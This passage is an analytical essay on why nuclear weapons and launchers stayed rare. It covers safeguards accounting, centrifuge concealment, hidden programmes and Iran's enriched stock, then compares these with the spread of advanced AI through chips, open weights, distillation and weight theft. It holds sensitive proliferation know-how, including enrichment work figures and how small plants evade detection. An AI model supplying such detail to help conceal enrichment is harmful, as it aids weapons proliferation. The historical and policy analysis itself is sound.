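Pakistan had outside help with enrichment, but it also wanted the bomb more than South Korea did and had less to lose. India had defeated Pakistan in 1971 and exploded a nuclear device in 1974, and no ally offered Pakistan protection comparable to South Korea's. When France refused, Pakistan looked for another route, while South Korea largely gave up.

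Two countries cannot settle the question, but the wider record supports the same conclusion. Most capable states abstained because they saw little need for a bomb, had an ally to protect them, or feared how a great power they depended on would react. Withholding technology mattered most for weaker states such as Libya, and it often gave the other measures time to work. The small number of nuclear powers is therefore poor evidence that withholding a technology is enough to stop its spread when many capable states want it.

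### When the guarantees weaken

If states forgo the bomb because an ally protects them, their restraint should be at risk when they doubt that protection. This is now being tested, because America's allies have begun to doubt its protection. Panda traces their doubts to a change in America's attitude towards them. At the Munich Security Conference in February 2025, Vice President Vance attacked European governments instead of reassuring them. Britain and France, Europe's two nuclear powers, began exploring how they might help protect their neighbours.

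South Korea has again raised the possibility of building the bomb. In early 2023 its president, Yoon Suk Yeol, said that the country would build nuclear weapons or bring in American ones if the North Korean threat grew. That April the United States agreed to form a new group to consult with South Korea on nuclear planning, and announced a visit by a nuclear-armed submarine. Horschig sees a risk that other American allies will learn to talk about the bomb to get more protection. Burr cites South Korean estimates that the country could make a testable device in six to nine months, so a lack of technology would no longer hold it back for long.

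The remaining obstacles are mostly political. Panda thinks that a secret programme would probably be discovered, and that an open one would bring Chinese sanctions and diplomatic isolation even if Washington approved. South Korea depends heavily on trade, so that prospect is a serious deterrent. No American ally is known to have begun a weapons programme since these doubts returned.

More states may nevertheless become capable of building a bomb. According to a commentary by RSIS (2026), a research school in Singapore, Russia has more than 40 percent of the world's enrichment capacity, and an American law bans imports of its enriched uranium from 2028. Several countries are therefore considering building their own enrichment plants to secure their fuel supply, though RSIS stresses that this is not necessarily a step towards weapons. In November 2025 the United States said it would support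 a process leading to civilian enrichment and reprocessing in South Korea, fifty years after forcing the country to cancel a reprocessing plant.

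## How far did control depend on seeing what states were doing?

Washington could stop South Korea's reprocessing plant because it knew about the plant before anyone had built it. Threats, guarantees and treaties all rely on such knowledge, since nobody can punish a state for a programme that nobody has noticed. Some activities are impossible to hide, while others fit inside an ordinary factory:

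| Activity | What gives it away | Can a state hide it? |
|---|---|---|
| Orbital launch | Engine heat, which early-warning satellites detect, and the satellite itself | No |
| Nuclear test | Shock waves through the ground, and often radioactive gas | Hardly ever |
| Gaseous diffusion plant, the early way to enrich uranium | Enormous size and use of electricity | Not for long |
| Working reactor | Waste heat and cooling water | With difficulty |
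| Reactor under construction | The building, the suppliers and the workers | Sometimes, for years |
| Centrifuge plant | Very little, apart from purchases and people who talk | Often |

Governments have often been unable to prevent launches they could see. When North Korea reached orbit in December 2012, UN resolutions already banned it from launching anything that used ballistic missile technology. Other governments saw the launch, but those that objected had few penalties left to threaten.

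The first enrichment plants were nearly as conspicuous. Gaseous diffusion enriches uranium only slightly in each step, so a plant has to repeat the step many times (Federation of American Scientists, *Centrifuges and Nuclear Weapon Proliferation*). The wartime plant at Oak Ridge employed some 12,000 people, covered 44 acres under one roof and used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit, according to the nuclear engineer Scott Kemp, quoted in Milan (2025), *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons*. A reactor is smaller but gives off a lot of heat, which makes it hard to hide, though a government could say it was for research.

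### How inspectors account for uranium and plutonium

IAEA safeguards rely on a simple physical fact. Outside a reactor, the quantity of each isotope stays the same whatever a plant does to it, as Acton explains in *On the Regulation of Dual-Use Nuclear Technology*. For an enrichment plant this gives a balance:

F × x_F = P × x_P + W × x_W

F is the mass of uranium fed in, P is the mass that comes out as product, W is the mass left as waste, and each x is the share of uranium-235 in that stream. Suppose an operator feeds in 1,000 kilograms of natural uranium, containing 7 kilograms of uranium-235, and declares 100 kilograms of product enriched to 5 percent. The product contains 5 kilograms of uranium-235, so the 900 kilograms of waste should contain the other 2 kilograms. If inspectors find less, either someone has removed material or the measurements are wrong.

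The IAEA tries to detect the loss of enough material for one bomb, which it sets at 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 8 kilograms of plutonium. Some experts think even a beginner could build one with less. Measurement error is a bigger difficulty in large plants. If a reprocessing plant handles 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and inspectors can measure it to within 1 percent, 80 kilograms remain uncertain, ten times the IAEA's figure for one bomb. Inspectors also lack the time to check every item in most states, so they take samples. Acton concludes that they can offer statistical confidence, but never certainty, that nothing is missing.

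Control also depends on finding out in time. The IAEA compares its detection time with the conversion time, which is how long a state would need to turn nuclear material into metal parts for a bomb. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes the official definitions, which allow slower detection in states where the agency has concluded there is no hidden nuclear work.

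Enrichment plants leave inspectors little time to detect a move to make bombs. Engineers measure the work of enrichment in separative work units. Making enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb takes about 5,000 units from natural uranium, but only about 1,200 from reactor fuel enriched to 5 percent, because three quarters of the work is already done. In an idealised calculation, a commercial plant big enough to fuel thirty large reactors could make nine bombs' worth a day from its own stock of fuel. A real plant would first need rearranging, but monthly inspections could still easily come too late.

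Even perfect accounting would cover only what a state has declared, so a hidden plant that uses undeclared uranium would not appear in the accounts. One bomb takes about eight tonnes of natural uranium, but as metal that would fill less than half a cubic metre.

Acton notes that people often compare safeguards to a burglar alarm. If a government has something to lose from exposure, the threat of being exposed early deters it from using its plants for weapons, but safeguards cannot physically stop it.

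### Why the centrifuge is the hard case

A gas centrifuge is a tube that spins uranium gas so fast that the slightly heavier uranium-238 drifts towards the wall. One machine enriches the gas only slightly, so engineers connect many in a cascade, each passing gas slightly richer in uranium-235 to the next. The Manhattan Project dropped centrifuges because they kept breaking down. Gernot Zippe, an Austrian prisoner of war in the Soviet Union, helped to solve this problem there with a short tube on a reliable bearing. American intelligence agents intercepted him after his release in 1956, according to Physics Today's *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*. He then repeated his work at the University of Virginia.

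A centrifuge plant has almost none of the features that made Oak Ridge conspicuous. Kemp estimates that a plant able to enrich enough uranium for a bomb a year would fit in a high-school cafeteria and run on a single diesel generator. The gas inside the machines is below atmospheric pressure, so a leak mostly lets air in and releases little uranium to detect. Sampling the air over a whole country is very expensive and leaves gaps.

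The cost is less certain. Kemp thought in 2014 that such a plant might cost as little as $20 million, while Acton estimates that developing enrichment on a meaningful scale costs at least a few hundred million dollars. The two estimates probably cover different things, but a state starting from nothing has to pay for both the development and the plant.

A small building can also hold thousands of centrifuges. Zippe's Virginia centrifuge did about 0.43 units of separative work a year, so making a bomb a year would have taken nearly 12,000 of them. A somewhat better German version did about one unit, but a bomb a year would still have taken 5,000 machines, all spinning for months without crashing. So even after a state has solved the design problems and built a prototype, most of the work may still lie ahead.

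### The American forecasts of 1960

In 1960 John McCone, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), warned that a centrifuge plant would need little power and have no effects that would easily reveal it. Senator Albert Gore Sr. said that weapons-grade material was now "within the reach of not just a few but of many nations", according to Time's *Atoms at Retail*.

The AEC's contractor, Union Carbide, estimated how long different kinds of country would need to build a plant and produce highly enriched uranium. The National Security Archive (2012) published its declassified report, along with details of a revision from 1964:

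| Kind of country | Examples in 1960 | Years needed, 1960 estimate | Years needed, 1964 estimate | 1964 estimate, with knowledge of American work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly industrial | West Germany, Sweden | 5 | 8 | 5 |
| Some industry | Israel, Brazil | 6.5 | 9 | 7 |
| Little industry | Cuba, Egypt | 8, with help from an industrial country | Not possible alone | 9, with foreign advisers and equipment |

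The 1960 report called a small centrifuge plant "difficult to detect, especially in an industrial country". It estimated that the plant would need about four megawatts of power, compared with hundreds or even thousands for gaseous diffusion. But it also said that nobody was known to have run even two centrifuges connected together. A Union Carbide team of no more than 15 people then learned to make every component and had a cascade working at 80 percent efficiency within 15 months. The company's later time estimates were longer than its first ones, perhaps because it had learned how much could go wrong in going from a working cascade to a full plant.

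Another AEC official, Algie Wells, thought that 20 to 30 countries besides the leaders had the skills to develop centrifuges. He was worried because the Dutch and West German work was unclassified, and wanted both governments to make it secret. The State Department foresaw that if West Germany suddenly classified its research, its neighbours might suspect it of building a bomb.

Secrecy came too late in any case, because Zippe had already described his centrifuge design in an unclassified report in July 1960. A copy later reached the head of Iraq's centrifuge programme.

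### What Kemp found

In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, Kemp (2014) used the history of these programmes to ask whether technology controls could still stop a state from making centrifuges. Kemp, a former State Department science adviser, interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran, and drew on formerly secret American and British studies.

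Summaries of Kemp's work give different totals from his own, which are the ones to use. MIT News' *3 Questions* and Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) mention 21 programmes, while Kemp's abstract gives 20 countries that succeeded in acquiring centrifuges. The 21st programme may be one that did not succeed. Jenkins, in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, says that 13 states needed no outside help, while Kemp's chapter in Sokolski's *Moving Beyond Pretense* (2014) gives 14.

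Seventeen of the twenty countries began with simple machines that export controls do not effectively cover. Fourteen of those developed them far enough to make weapons material without foreign assistance. Prototypes typically took 10 to 20 engineers one to two years. Australia started with one chemical engineer and one mechanical engineer, and had three to six researchers on the project in its first three years.

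Kemp concludes that technology stopped being a real barrier in the 1970s and 1980s, because ordinary engineering improved everywhere while the machine needed for a bomb stayed the same. He thinks nearly any country could now build simple centrifuges and that export controls cannot stop them, so governments have to address why states want the bomb. He told MIT News that security comes down to "the difficult business of politics". He would still keep the controls, because they make advanced centrifuges harder to get and add to the difficulties of badly organised states such as Libya.

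His evidence is strong on what is possible but weaker on what is likely, because a list of countries that succeeded doesn't show how often countries fail. Fourteen of the twenty successful countries managed alone, but this does not mean that a country working alone has a 70 percent chance of success. The short times are also for prototypes. Even with stolen plans, Pakistan needed about six years to complete its centrifuge design.

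### Those who could and those who wanted to

Very few of these programmes led to a bomb. Pakistan is the only state whose first weapon used uranium from centrifuges, although North Korea has since added centrifuges to its programme. Australia, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands and Sweden worked on centrifuges but never built a weapon. Wells was about right on how many countries could develop centrifuges, but Gore's fear that many nations would use them for weapons has not come true. The 1960s forecasts of new nuclear powers went wrong in the same way.

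Most states that wanted a bomb could not build centrifuges unaided. *Gas Centrifuges and Nuclear Proliferation*, a presentation on illicit trade, lists Pakistan, Iraq, Iran and North Korea as the main countries of concern and concludes that none had the ability at home. All four bought abroad, and such purchases can reveal a programme, as they did with the Khan network.

Kemp could answer that these states bought parts because it was quicker, and would have made their own if they couldn't buy them. There is some support for this from North Korea. In a 2013 interview with MIT News, Kemp described searching journals, patents and research reports for signs that the country was making what it needed, such as changes to a steel factory or electronics to control very fast motors. If a state makes its own parts, there are no shipments to intercept, and outsiders have to rely on much fainter clues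 like these.

Kemp and his critics can list only the programmes that somebody discovered, so both would miss a state that built a small plant alone and told nobody. Probably few such plants led to weapons, because a government that builds a bomb to deter its enemies eventually wants them to know about it. There could be more hidden plants in states that stopped short of a bomb.

### How the hidden programmes came to light

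The discoveries that we know of came from many sources, and seldom from checking accounts:

| Hidden site | How outsiders learned of it | How far it had got |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq's enrichment plants, 1991 | Inspections after a lost war, with help from a defector | Had made very little enriched uranium |
| Iran's plant at Natanz, 2002 | An exiled opposition group made it public | Under construction |
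| Syria's reactor, 2007 | Israel obtained photographs from inside | Nearly finished |
| Iran's plant at Fordow, 2009 | American, British and French intelligence | Under construction, with no centrifuges installed |
| North Korea's centrifuge plant, 2010 | North Korea showed it to American visitors | About 2,000 centrifuges installed |

**Iraq** embarrassed the IAEA most. Inspectors visited its main nuclear centre at Tuwaitha about twice a year and found the declared material in order, while scientists worked on the bomb in other buildings on the same site. Iraq's main enrichment effort relied on calutrons, large magnetic separators that the United States had used in the Manhattan Project and then abandoned. Western analysts did not expect anyone to revive them. After the Gulf War, laboratories found traces of enriched uranium on the clothes of hostages whom Iraq had held near its nuclear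 sites. In June 1991 inspectors photographed lorries driving away with calutron parts. The inspectors had this access only because Iraq, after its defeat, had to admit them almost anywhere, an obligation no ordinary NPT member had.

The IAEA responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, an agreement that lets inspectors visit undeclared places at short notice and take samples. States can decline to sign it. Olli Heinonen, who used to run the agency's safeguards, argues in Sokolski's volume that the agency could also make more use of its existing power to order special inspections.

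**Syria** hid a reactor, which should have been easier to find. Its builders put an outer building around it to disguise its shape. They cooled it with river water carried through underground pipes, so the site had no cooling towers. American analysts noticed the building in satellite pictures but could not tell what it was until they saw photographs taken at the site. Israel bombed it in September 2007, before it started up and gave off any heat.

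North Korea provides one clear example of successful accounting. In 1992 the IAEA analysed samples from its reprocessing plant and found that they did not match its declaration, which meant that it had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. The agency caught this because North Korea had declared the plant and let inspectors in. But no foreign government had publicly identified the centrifuge plant at Yongbyon, one of the most closely watched nuclear sites in the world, before North Korea revealed it in 2010.

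Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, was more optimistic. In 2014 he counted only nine states known or suspected to have done secret nuclear work while NPT members, and said that all but Iraq and Syria had chosen or been persuaded to stop well short of a bomb. North Korea fits this count poorly, since it cheated as a member, left the treaty and built the weapon. Still, most of the states known to have cheated stopped after others found out.

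Discovering a weapons program also does not help to control it if the government that discovers it prefers to keep quiet. Several chapters in Sokolski's volume describe American governments that had good intelligence and did little with it. Victor Gilinsky writes that President Nixon, and to a lesser extent President Johnson, excused or ignored evidence of Israel's bomb. Leonard Weiss, a former Senate official, argues that a flash off South Africa in 1979 was an Israeli nuclear test and that Washington did all it could to deny the possibility. Washington was also slow to act on what it knew about Khan and about North Korea's enrichment. In all these cases, it had other interests it did not want to damage.

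### Iran before and after June 2025

Iran's centrifuges came from designs that Khan had stolen and passed on. After Natanz was exposed, and later Fordow, under a mountain near Qom, inspectors worked at both sites. The 2015 nuclear deal went further than ordinary safeguards. It limited Iran to its most basic centrifuge for enrichment, according to Iran Watch, and let inspectors monitor uranium mines and the manufacture of centrifuge parts. This addressed the problem of undeclared sites, because a hidden plant needs both uranium and centrifuges, and inspectors were counting both at the source.

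The United States left the deal in 2018. Iran then broke the deal's limits step by step, and in February 2021 it stopped the extra monitoring. After that, the IAEA could still count the uranium at declared plants but no longer knew how many centrifuges Iran was making. Iran Watch's *Iran's Centrifuges* distinguishes two resulting dangers. Iran could "break out" by using its known plants to make bomb material quickly, or "sneak out" by making it at secret sites.

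Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and American forces struck Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan about a week later. The IAEA estimates that Iran then had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent. That is enough for nine or ten bombs if Iran enriches it further, and about 99 percent of the enrichment work is already done. Taking one bomb's worth from 60 percent to weapons grade requires only about 60 separative work units, which 200 simple centrifuges could in principle provide in four months. Producing the same amount from natural uranium would take 5,000 of them a year. A plant to finish the enrichment could therefore be far smaller than the ones that foreign intelligence took years to find.

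Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA in July 2025. Inspectors later returned to some undamaged sites, but in November the agency reported that it had not had access to the enriched uranium for five months and that verification of it was long overdue. The agency also could not say how many centrifuges had survived, and it had not visited a new enrichment site that Iran announced just before the war. The United States and Israel began attacking again at the end of February 2026, which made an orderly inventory even harder.

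The strikes therefore destroyed equipment but also left outsiders knowing much less about Iran's programme. Before June 2025 the IAEA knew how much uranium enriched to 60 percent Iran had and where it was. Afterwards Iran had clearly lost much of its capacity to enrich, but nobody could check what remained. Whether the damage was worth the lost knowledge depends on how much Iran still wants a bomb, and the bombing may well have strengthened that desire.

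### When inspection is itself a danger

Iranian officials accused the IAEA of helping the attackers. Whether or not the accusation was fair, a list of uranium locations made for inspectors would also be useful for planning an air strike. Coe and Vaynman built a general theory on this problem in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020). They set out to explain why rivals seldom agree to arm less, even though doing so could save them a great deal of money.

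Their explanation is that inspection shows whether a state is keeping its promise, but also reveals where its forces are, how strong they are and how to attack them. The more inspectors see, the more they learn about both. An agreement is possible only if one side can safely allow enough inspection to satisfy the other. If cheating is easy to hide and the inspected state is weak, no level of inspection is both sufficient and safe, and the two sides go on arming although both would prefer to stop.

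Coe and Vaynman apply this to Iraq after 1991, the great powers between the world wars and the superpowers in the Cold War. In Iraq, the most striking case, Saddam Hussein had reason to fear inspectors even when he had little left for them to find. Iraq secretly destroyed most of its banned weapons in 1991 but went on obstructing inspectors for years. American intelligence used the inspections to learn about Saddam's security forces, and in December 1998 the United States and Britain bombed Iraq.

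But a guilty state behaves the same way. In 2003 the American government wrongly took Iraq's obstruction as a sign that it still had the weapons. Today, we cannot tell from Iran's refusal alone whether it is trying to keep its uranium from being bombed or hiding a plan to use it in a weapon.

Careful rules can sometimes let inspectors check a plant without seeing what the state wants to keep secret. In 2004 Brazil refused to show inspectors its centrifuges, saying it needed to protect commercial secrets. They agreed that the machines would stay behind panels but inspectors could check the pipes and the uranium. This worked because Brazil was protecting a design and did not expect anyone to attack the plant.

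### When military and civilian use look alike

In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and the political scientist Tristan Volpe extend the argument to dual-use technology. They think two features matter. One is how easily outsiders can tell military from civilian use, which determines how closely inspectors have to look. The other is how far the technology is integrated into the economy and the armed forces, which determines how much else inspectors would see.

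| | Used in few places | Used almost everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to recognise** | Light inspection is enough | Light inspection is enough |
| **Military use hard to recognise** | Needs close inspection, which states may accept | Needs close inspection, which states are likely to refuse |

They argue that agreements are least likely in the bottom right corner. They classified modern weapons technologies by both features and report that the record of past agreements supports the theory. The classification takes judgement, and a technology may look easier to inspect once inspections have begun.

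Uranium enrichment belongs at the bottom left. The same centrifuges make reactor fuel and bomb material, so inspectors have to get close, but by Acton's count only 14 states operated enrichment plants. A government can admit inspectors to a few such plants without opening its factories and army bases. This helps explain why the NPT could have inspections at all. The advantage disappears when inspectors are looking for a secret plant, which could be in any of those factories or bases.

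Governments can also change how easy misuse is to recognise. Kemp describes how suppliers promoted light-water reactors, which need new fuel only every one or two years. Making good weapons plutonium in one requires refuelling more often, which would look suspicious. The United States also gave up reprocessing its own fuel in the 1970s and argued that nobody needed it. But light-water reactors run on enriched uranium, so countries that bought them had a new reason to want enrichment, which is harder to detect than plutonium production.

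Lasers may eventually make enrichment even harder to detect. GE Hitachi, an American-Japanese company, said that a plant using its Silex laser process would be smaller than a centrifuge plant and use less energy, which would presumably make it easier to hide. The American nuclear regulator licensed such a plant in 2012 without weighing that risk, because it considered that the executive branch's responsibility. According to Acton, the executive branch ignored it. The only assessment by anyone with detailed knowledge of the process was GE Hitachi's own, which was reportedly seven pages long, including three pages of author biographies.

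## Does advanced AI share the features that kept the bomb and the launcher rare?

The AI systems that matter most here are general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT. Companies train them on huge amounts of text and other data, using large numbers of specialised chips. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to a request. The weights are stored as a computer file, and anyone with the file and enough hardware can run the model.

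| Feature | Nuclear bomb | Satellite launcher | Leading AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of entry | Very high, largely because of fissile material | High, but start-ups have met it | Very high to train, far lower to run |
| Scarce physical input | Fissile material | Nothing comparable, though engines and guidance are hard to make | Advanced chips in large numbers |
| Tacit knowledge | Essential | Essential | Important for training, much less so for use |
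| Copying the finished product | Each bomb needs more fissile material | Most launches need a new rocket | Means copying a file |
| Visibility | Tests are hard to hide, centrifuge plants easier | Launches are impossible to hide | Big data centres are easy to see, but not what they compute |
| Civilian value | None for the bomb, high for reactors | High | Very high, in almost every industry |
| Developers | States | States, and since 1990 also companies | Mostly companies |
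| Available as a service | No, though allies promise protection | Yes | Yes, cheaply and at once |

In most of these respects, AI is closer to the launcher than to the bomb. Companies build both AI and launchers, largely for civilian customers, and a country without its own can pay to use someone else's. Most states able to build the bomb chose not to, but states have little reason to show the same restraint with AI, because a better model is useful to almost any business or ministry and no treaty commits states to forgo one.

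Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, count 51 notable AI models built by firms in 2023 and only two built by governments. They also argue that nuclear technology has a sharp line between peaceful and military use, whereas the same AI system could help a chemist design a drug or a terrorist make a nerve agent. The nuclear line is less sharp than they claim, because centrifuges serve both purposes. But inspectors can measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium, and no comparable measurement exists for what someone intends to do with a model.

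The comparison is still useful despite these differences. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She points out that finding a nuclear policy unlikely to work for AI is also useful.

### Chips in place of fissile material

Advanced chips are the closest thing AI has to fissile material, and Hatz describes several proposals to control them in a similar way. Their production is more concentrated than uranium enrichment. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, dominates the manufacture of the most advanced chips and depends on machines from one Dutch company, ASML, while 14 states have operated enrichment plants.

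AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) nevertheless argues that no input to AI can be kept from outsiders the way fissile material can. Smugglers have reportedly taken large numbers of advanced chips to China, Chinese companies may learn to make their own, and developers keep finding ways to do more with less computing power.

The biggest difference is probably that the computing power needed to reach a given level of AI keeps falling, while a bomb cannot work without a certain minimum of fissile material. According to data from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, training OpenAI's GPT-4 (March 2023) took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, took about a sixth as many and scored higher on Epoch AI's index of general ability.

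Staying in the lead takes more and more computing power. By Epoch AI's estimates, training Grok 4, which the American company xAI released in July 2025, took about 24 times as much computing power as training GPT-4, though Epoch calls the Grok 4 estimate speculative. A shortage of chips can therefore keep a country from leading, but the country may still reach the leaders' earlier level a little later.

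A developer can also rent chips in another country. Chinese companies have long rented computing power from data centres elsewhere in Asia, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. The article cites a Reuters report that the Chinese developer Z.ai postponed releases after the United States tightened its rules on such rentals. If the report is right, access to chips does limit what Chinese developers can do, but it also shows how far they had got with rented hardware.

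### Training a model, having one and using one

"Having AI" can mean three things, and each spreads differently:

| | What it takes | Who can do it | Nearest parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a leading model | Many advanced chips, data and skilled staff | A few companies | Building a bomb or a launcher |
| Possessing a trained model | The weights and enough hardware to run them | Anyone with that hardware, if the weights are public | Receiving a finished bomb, which no state ever has |
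| Using a model as a service | An account and an internet connection | Anyone the supplier will accept | Buying a launch |

A model is open-weight if its weights are public, and closed if the developer keeps them private and sells only the use of the model. In tests reported in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) used closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic over the internet, but downloaded GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, and ran it on its own servers.

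The supplier of a closed model can watch for misuse, ban users, improve the safeguards or withdraw the model. According to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis by the British government's AI Security Institute, a developer permanently loses these options once it releases the weights. Users can then remove the safeguards and pass on copies.

Open-weight models can also be very cheap to use. AISI had several models attempt a long attack on a simulated company network. At advertised prices, one attempt cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

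Public weights also make it harder for a supplier to refuse service. Europe built Ariane partly because it could not rely on the United States to launch its satellites. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* explains that any company with servers can offer a published model to its customers. A customer refused by one company can therefore go to another, which removes one reason for a country to train its own model. Other reasons remain. The Manhattan Institute, an American think tank, is uneasy, for example, about relying on models from companies that must obey Beijing's content rules.

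Downloading a model does not give a country the ability to train the next one. South Korea was in a similar position when it bought finished rocket first stages from Russia, except that it had to pay for each one and Russia could have stopped delivering them.

### How many AI states are there?

As with launchers, the number of states that have the technology depends on how they are counted. One reasonable rule counts a state if a developer based there has trained a model at least as good as the best publicly available model of a year earlier. In late May 2026 that meant matching OpenAI's o3, which was released in April 2025 and scores 147 on Epoch AI's index. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI in the United States met this standard, as did Moonshot AI, Alibaba and Z.ai in China.

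| Rule | Total | States |
|---|---|---|
| Home of the developer with the best public model | 1 | United States |
| Home of a developer no more than a year behind | Probably 2 | United States, China |
| Home of a developer that has trained any general-purpose language model on Epoch AI's index | At least 4 | The same, plus France and the United Arab Emirates |

The French company Mistral AI was further behind. Its Mixtral 8x22B, released in April 2024, scored below the original GPT-4, released 13 months earlier. This result is old, and a strong new French model would raise the middle count to three.

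Britain could arguably be counted too. Epoch AI lists Google DeepMind as American because its owner is American, but DeepMind's headquarters are in London. Rocket Lab put New Zealand on the list of launching states in a similar way. If we counted only countries that make every essential part themselves, as the strict rule for launchers does, the count would probably be zero. American developers depend on chips from Taiwan, and Taiwan's chipmaker depends on Dutch machines.

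Only two states can train advanced AI models, but far more can run a model that someone else has published, and even more can pay to use one. The small number of states that can train these models is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that a powerful technology can stay within a few states.

### How far behind are the followers?

Researchers usually measure how quickly others follow by asking how long ago a closed model first did as well as today's best open-weight model. The best-known estimate is by Edwards and Emberson of Epoch AI, who published it in May 2026. Two newer ones come from Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, and Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

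| Source | Published | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General ability, average since January 2023 | 3 months |
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro in five fields, including unpublished tests | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General ability, average since January 2026 | 4 months, or 6 by a stricter rule |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months overall, 4 for hacking |
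| AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, hacking only | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | Later in 2026 | GLM-5.3, hacking only | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, general ability | 3 months |

Edwards and Emberson identified the best open-weight model available on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. They measured its lag from the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The average lag was four months. This method favours open-weight models, because one can count as having caught up while its score is still somewhat lower. When they required a higher score, the average lag rose to six months.

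They give two reasons why even this may be too short. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them more heavily for the public ones. Leading companies also keep some of their best models to themselves, so outsiders can't test and score them.

CAISI's results for DeepSeek V4 Pro show how much the choice of tests matters. The model was about two months behind on the tests DeepSeek chose to report, and about eight months behind on CAISI's own set. It nearly matched OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in mathematics, but scored 44 percent to GPT-5.5's 78 on a programming test that CAISI has never published. CAISI's figure is probably nearer the truth than DeepSeek's because CAISI committed itself to its tests before seeing the results, although an American agency might like to find a large American lead.

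Hacking ability gets separate attention because it could do serious harm. AISI tested models on 70 short tasks and on several simulated networks, where a model has to plan and carry out a long attack. Open-weight models were four or five months behind closed ones on the short tasks and about seven months behind on the networks. The gap had narrowed from the six to ten months AISI measured for most of 2025. But AISI warned that open-weight models might not repeat the large jumps that two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had made in April 2026.

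That warning was justified in the case of Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released on 16 July 2026. Axios wrote in *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) that the model had "all but erased" the American lead, citing its results in one kind of coding. A week later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it far behind at hacking. In 41 attempts to exploit flaws in browser software, it never managed to run code of its choice on the target, while the strongest American models did so 20 times on average. Kimi K3 did complete a 32-step attack in one of ten tries, on a simulated network with no active defenders.

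Raschka has the most recent figures. When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, the model matched one that Anthropic had released 64 days earlier. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, only because no better open-weight model had appeared. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Raschka uses public scores, so his figures probably understate the lag, for the reasons Edwards and Emberson give.

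Together, the estimates suggest a lag of roughly three to eight months, with no clear trend. Tom's Hardware forecasts that the lag could grow to nine months as Chinese developers find it harder to rent chips and learn from American models.

The Soviet Union took 49 months to match the American bomb, but it then had a weapon that would remain useful for decades. An AI developer that catches up with last spring's best model is still behind. AI Frontiers makes this point by arguing that a state either has the bomb or lacks it, while the value of AI depends on how good it is. A lag of a few months could therefore matter a great deal between two rival armed forces. It matters less if the worry is that somebody will use a model to attack a poorly defended hospital, because an older model may be good enough, and the lag mainly gives defenders time to prepare.

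### How the capability spreads

Some countries develop AI largely by themselves. Researchers from Tsinghua University in Beijing founded Z.ai in 2019, and it released its first large language model in March 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. Its revenue in 2025 was only $105 million, though it could also draw on money from investors. Such companies still build on foreign research. Nearly all of today's leading language models use the transformer, a design that Google researchers published in 2017 in a paper anyone could read.

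Hiring spreads the tacit knowledge that papers leave out. An engineer who has trained a large model knows which approaches failed, and can legally take much of that experience to a new employer. Qian Xuesen similarly brought his experience to China's missile programme. Hatz reports Ord's view that even security as tight as wartime Los Alamos's would not stop key AI ideas from leaking, so rival teams would stay close behind.

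A developer can also use a method called distillation, in which it sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model to answer in the same way. Many observers believe that Chinese companies have gained a lot from this, according to Tom's Hardware, but several of the companies deny it. American developers now hide much of their models' reasoning, and Anthropic described stronger defences in October 2026. Outsiders cannot easily establish how much distillation has contributed, because a model that gives similar answers may have learned from similar data.

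Distillation, which means training one AI model on another's answers, has no good parallel in the history of the bomb or the launcher. A country that bought a launch learned very little about building rockets. A company that sells access to its AI model also sells some of the training data needed to imitate it, because each answer is a small sample of what the model can do.

Stealing an AI model's weights could be more useful than stealing plans for the bomb, which still left most of the work to do. The weights would be the finished product, and the thief would need only the hardware and software to run them. In March 2023, about a week after Meta announced a model called LLaMA for approved researchers, someone posted its weights on a public website. The Manhattan Institute reports that leading American companies want legal permission to cooperate against Chinese theft and distillation. This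 shows they are worried, but not how often either has succeeded.

None of these routes is direct transfer between states. The closest equivalent is a government letting its companies sell advanced chips abroad. This resembles supplying an enrichment plant, because the buyer gets the means to make the product.

Publishing a model's weights is as deliberate as a direct transfer, but a company usually does it, and everyone can get the model. France could choose to help only Israel. Moonshot, a Chinese company, has no way to keep a model it publishes from China's enemies. Published weights are also a finished model, while readers of the Smyth Report on the Manhattan Project, or of Zippe's paper on his centrifuge, still had to build everything themselves.

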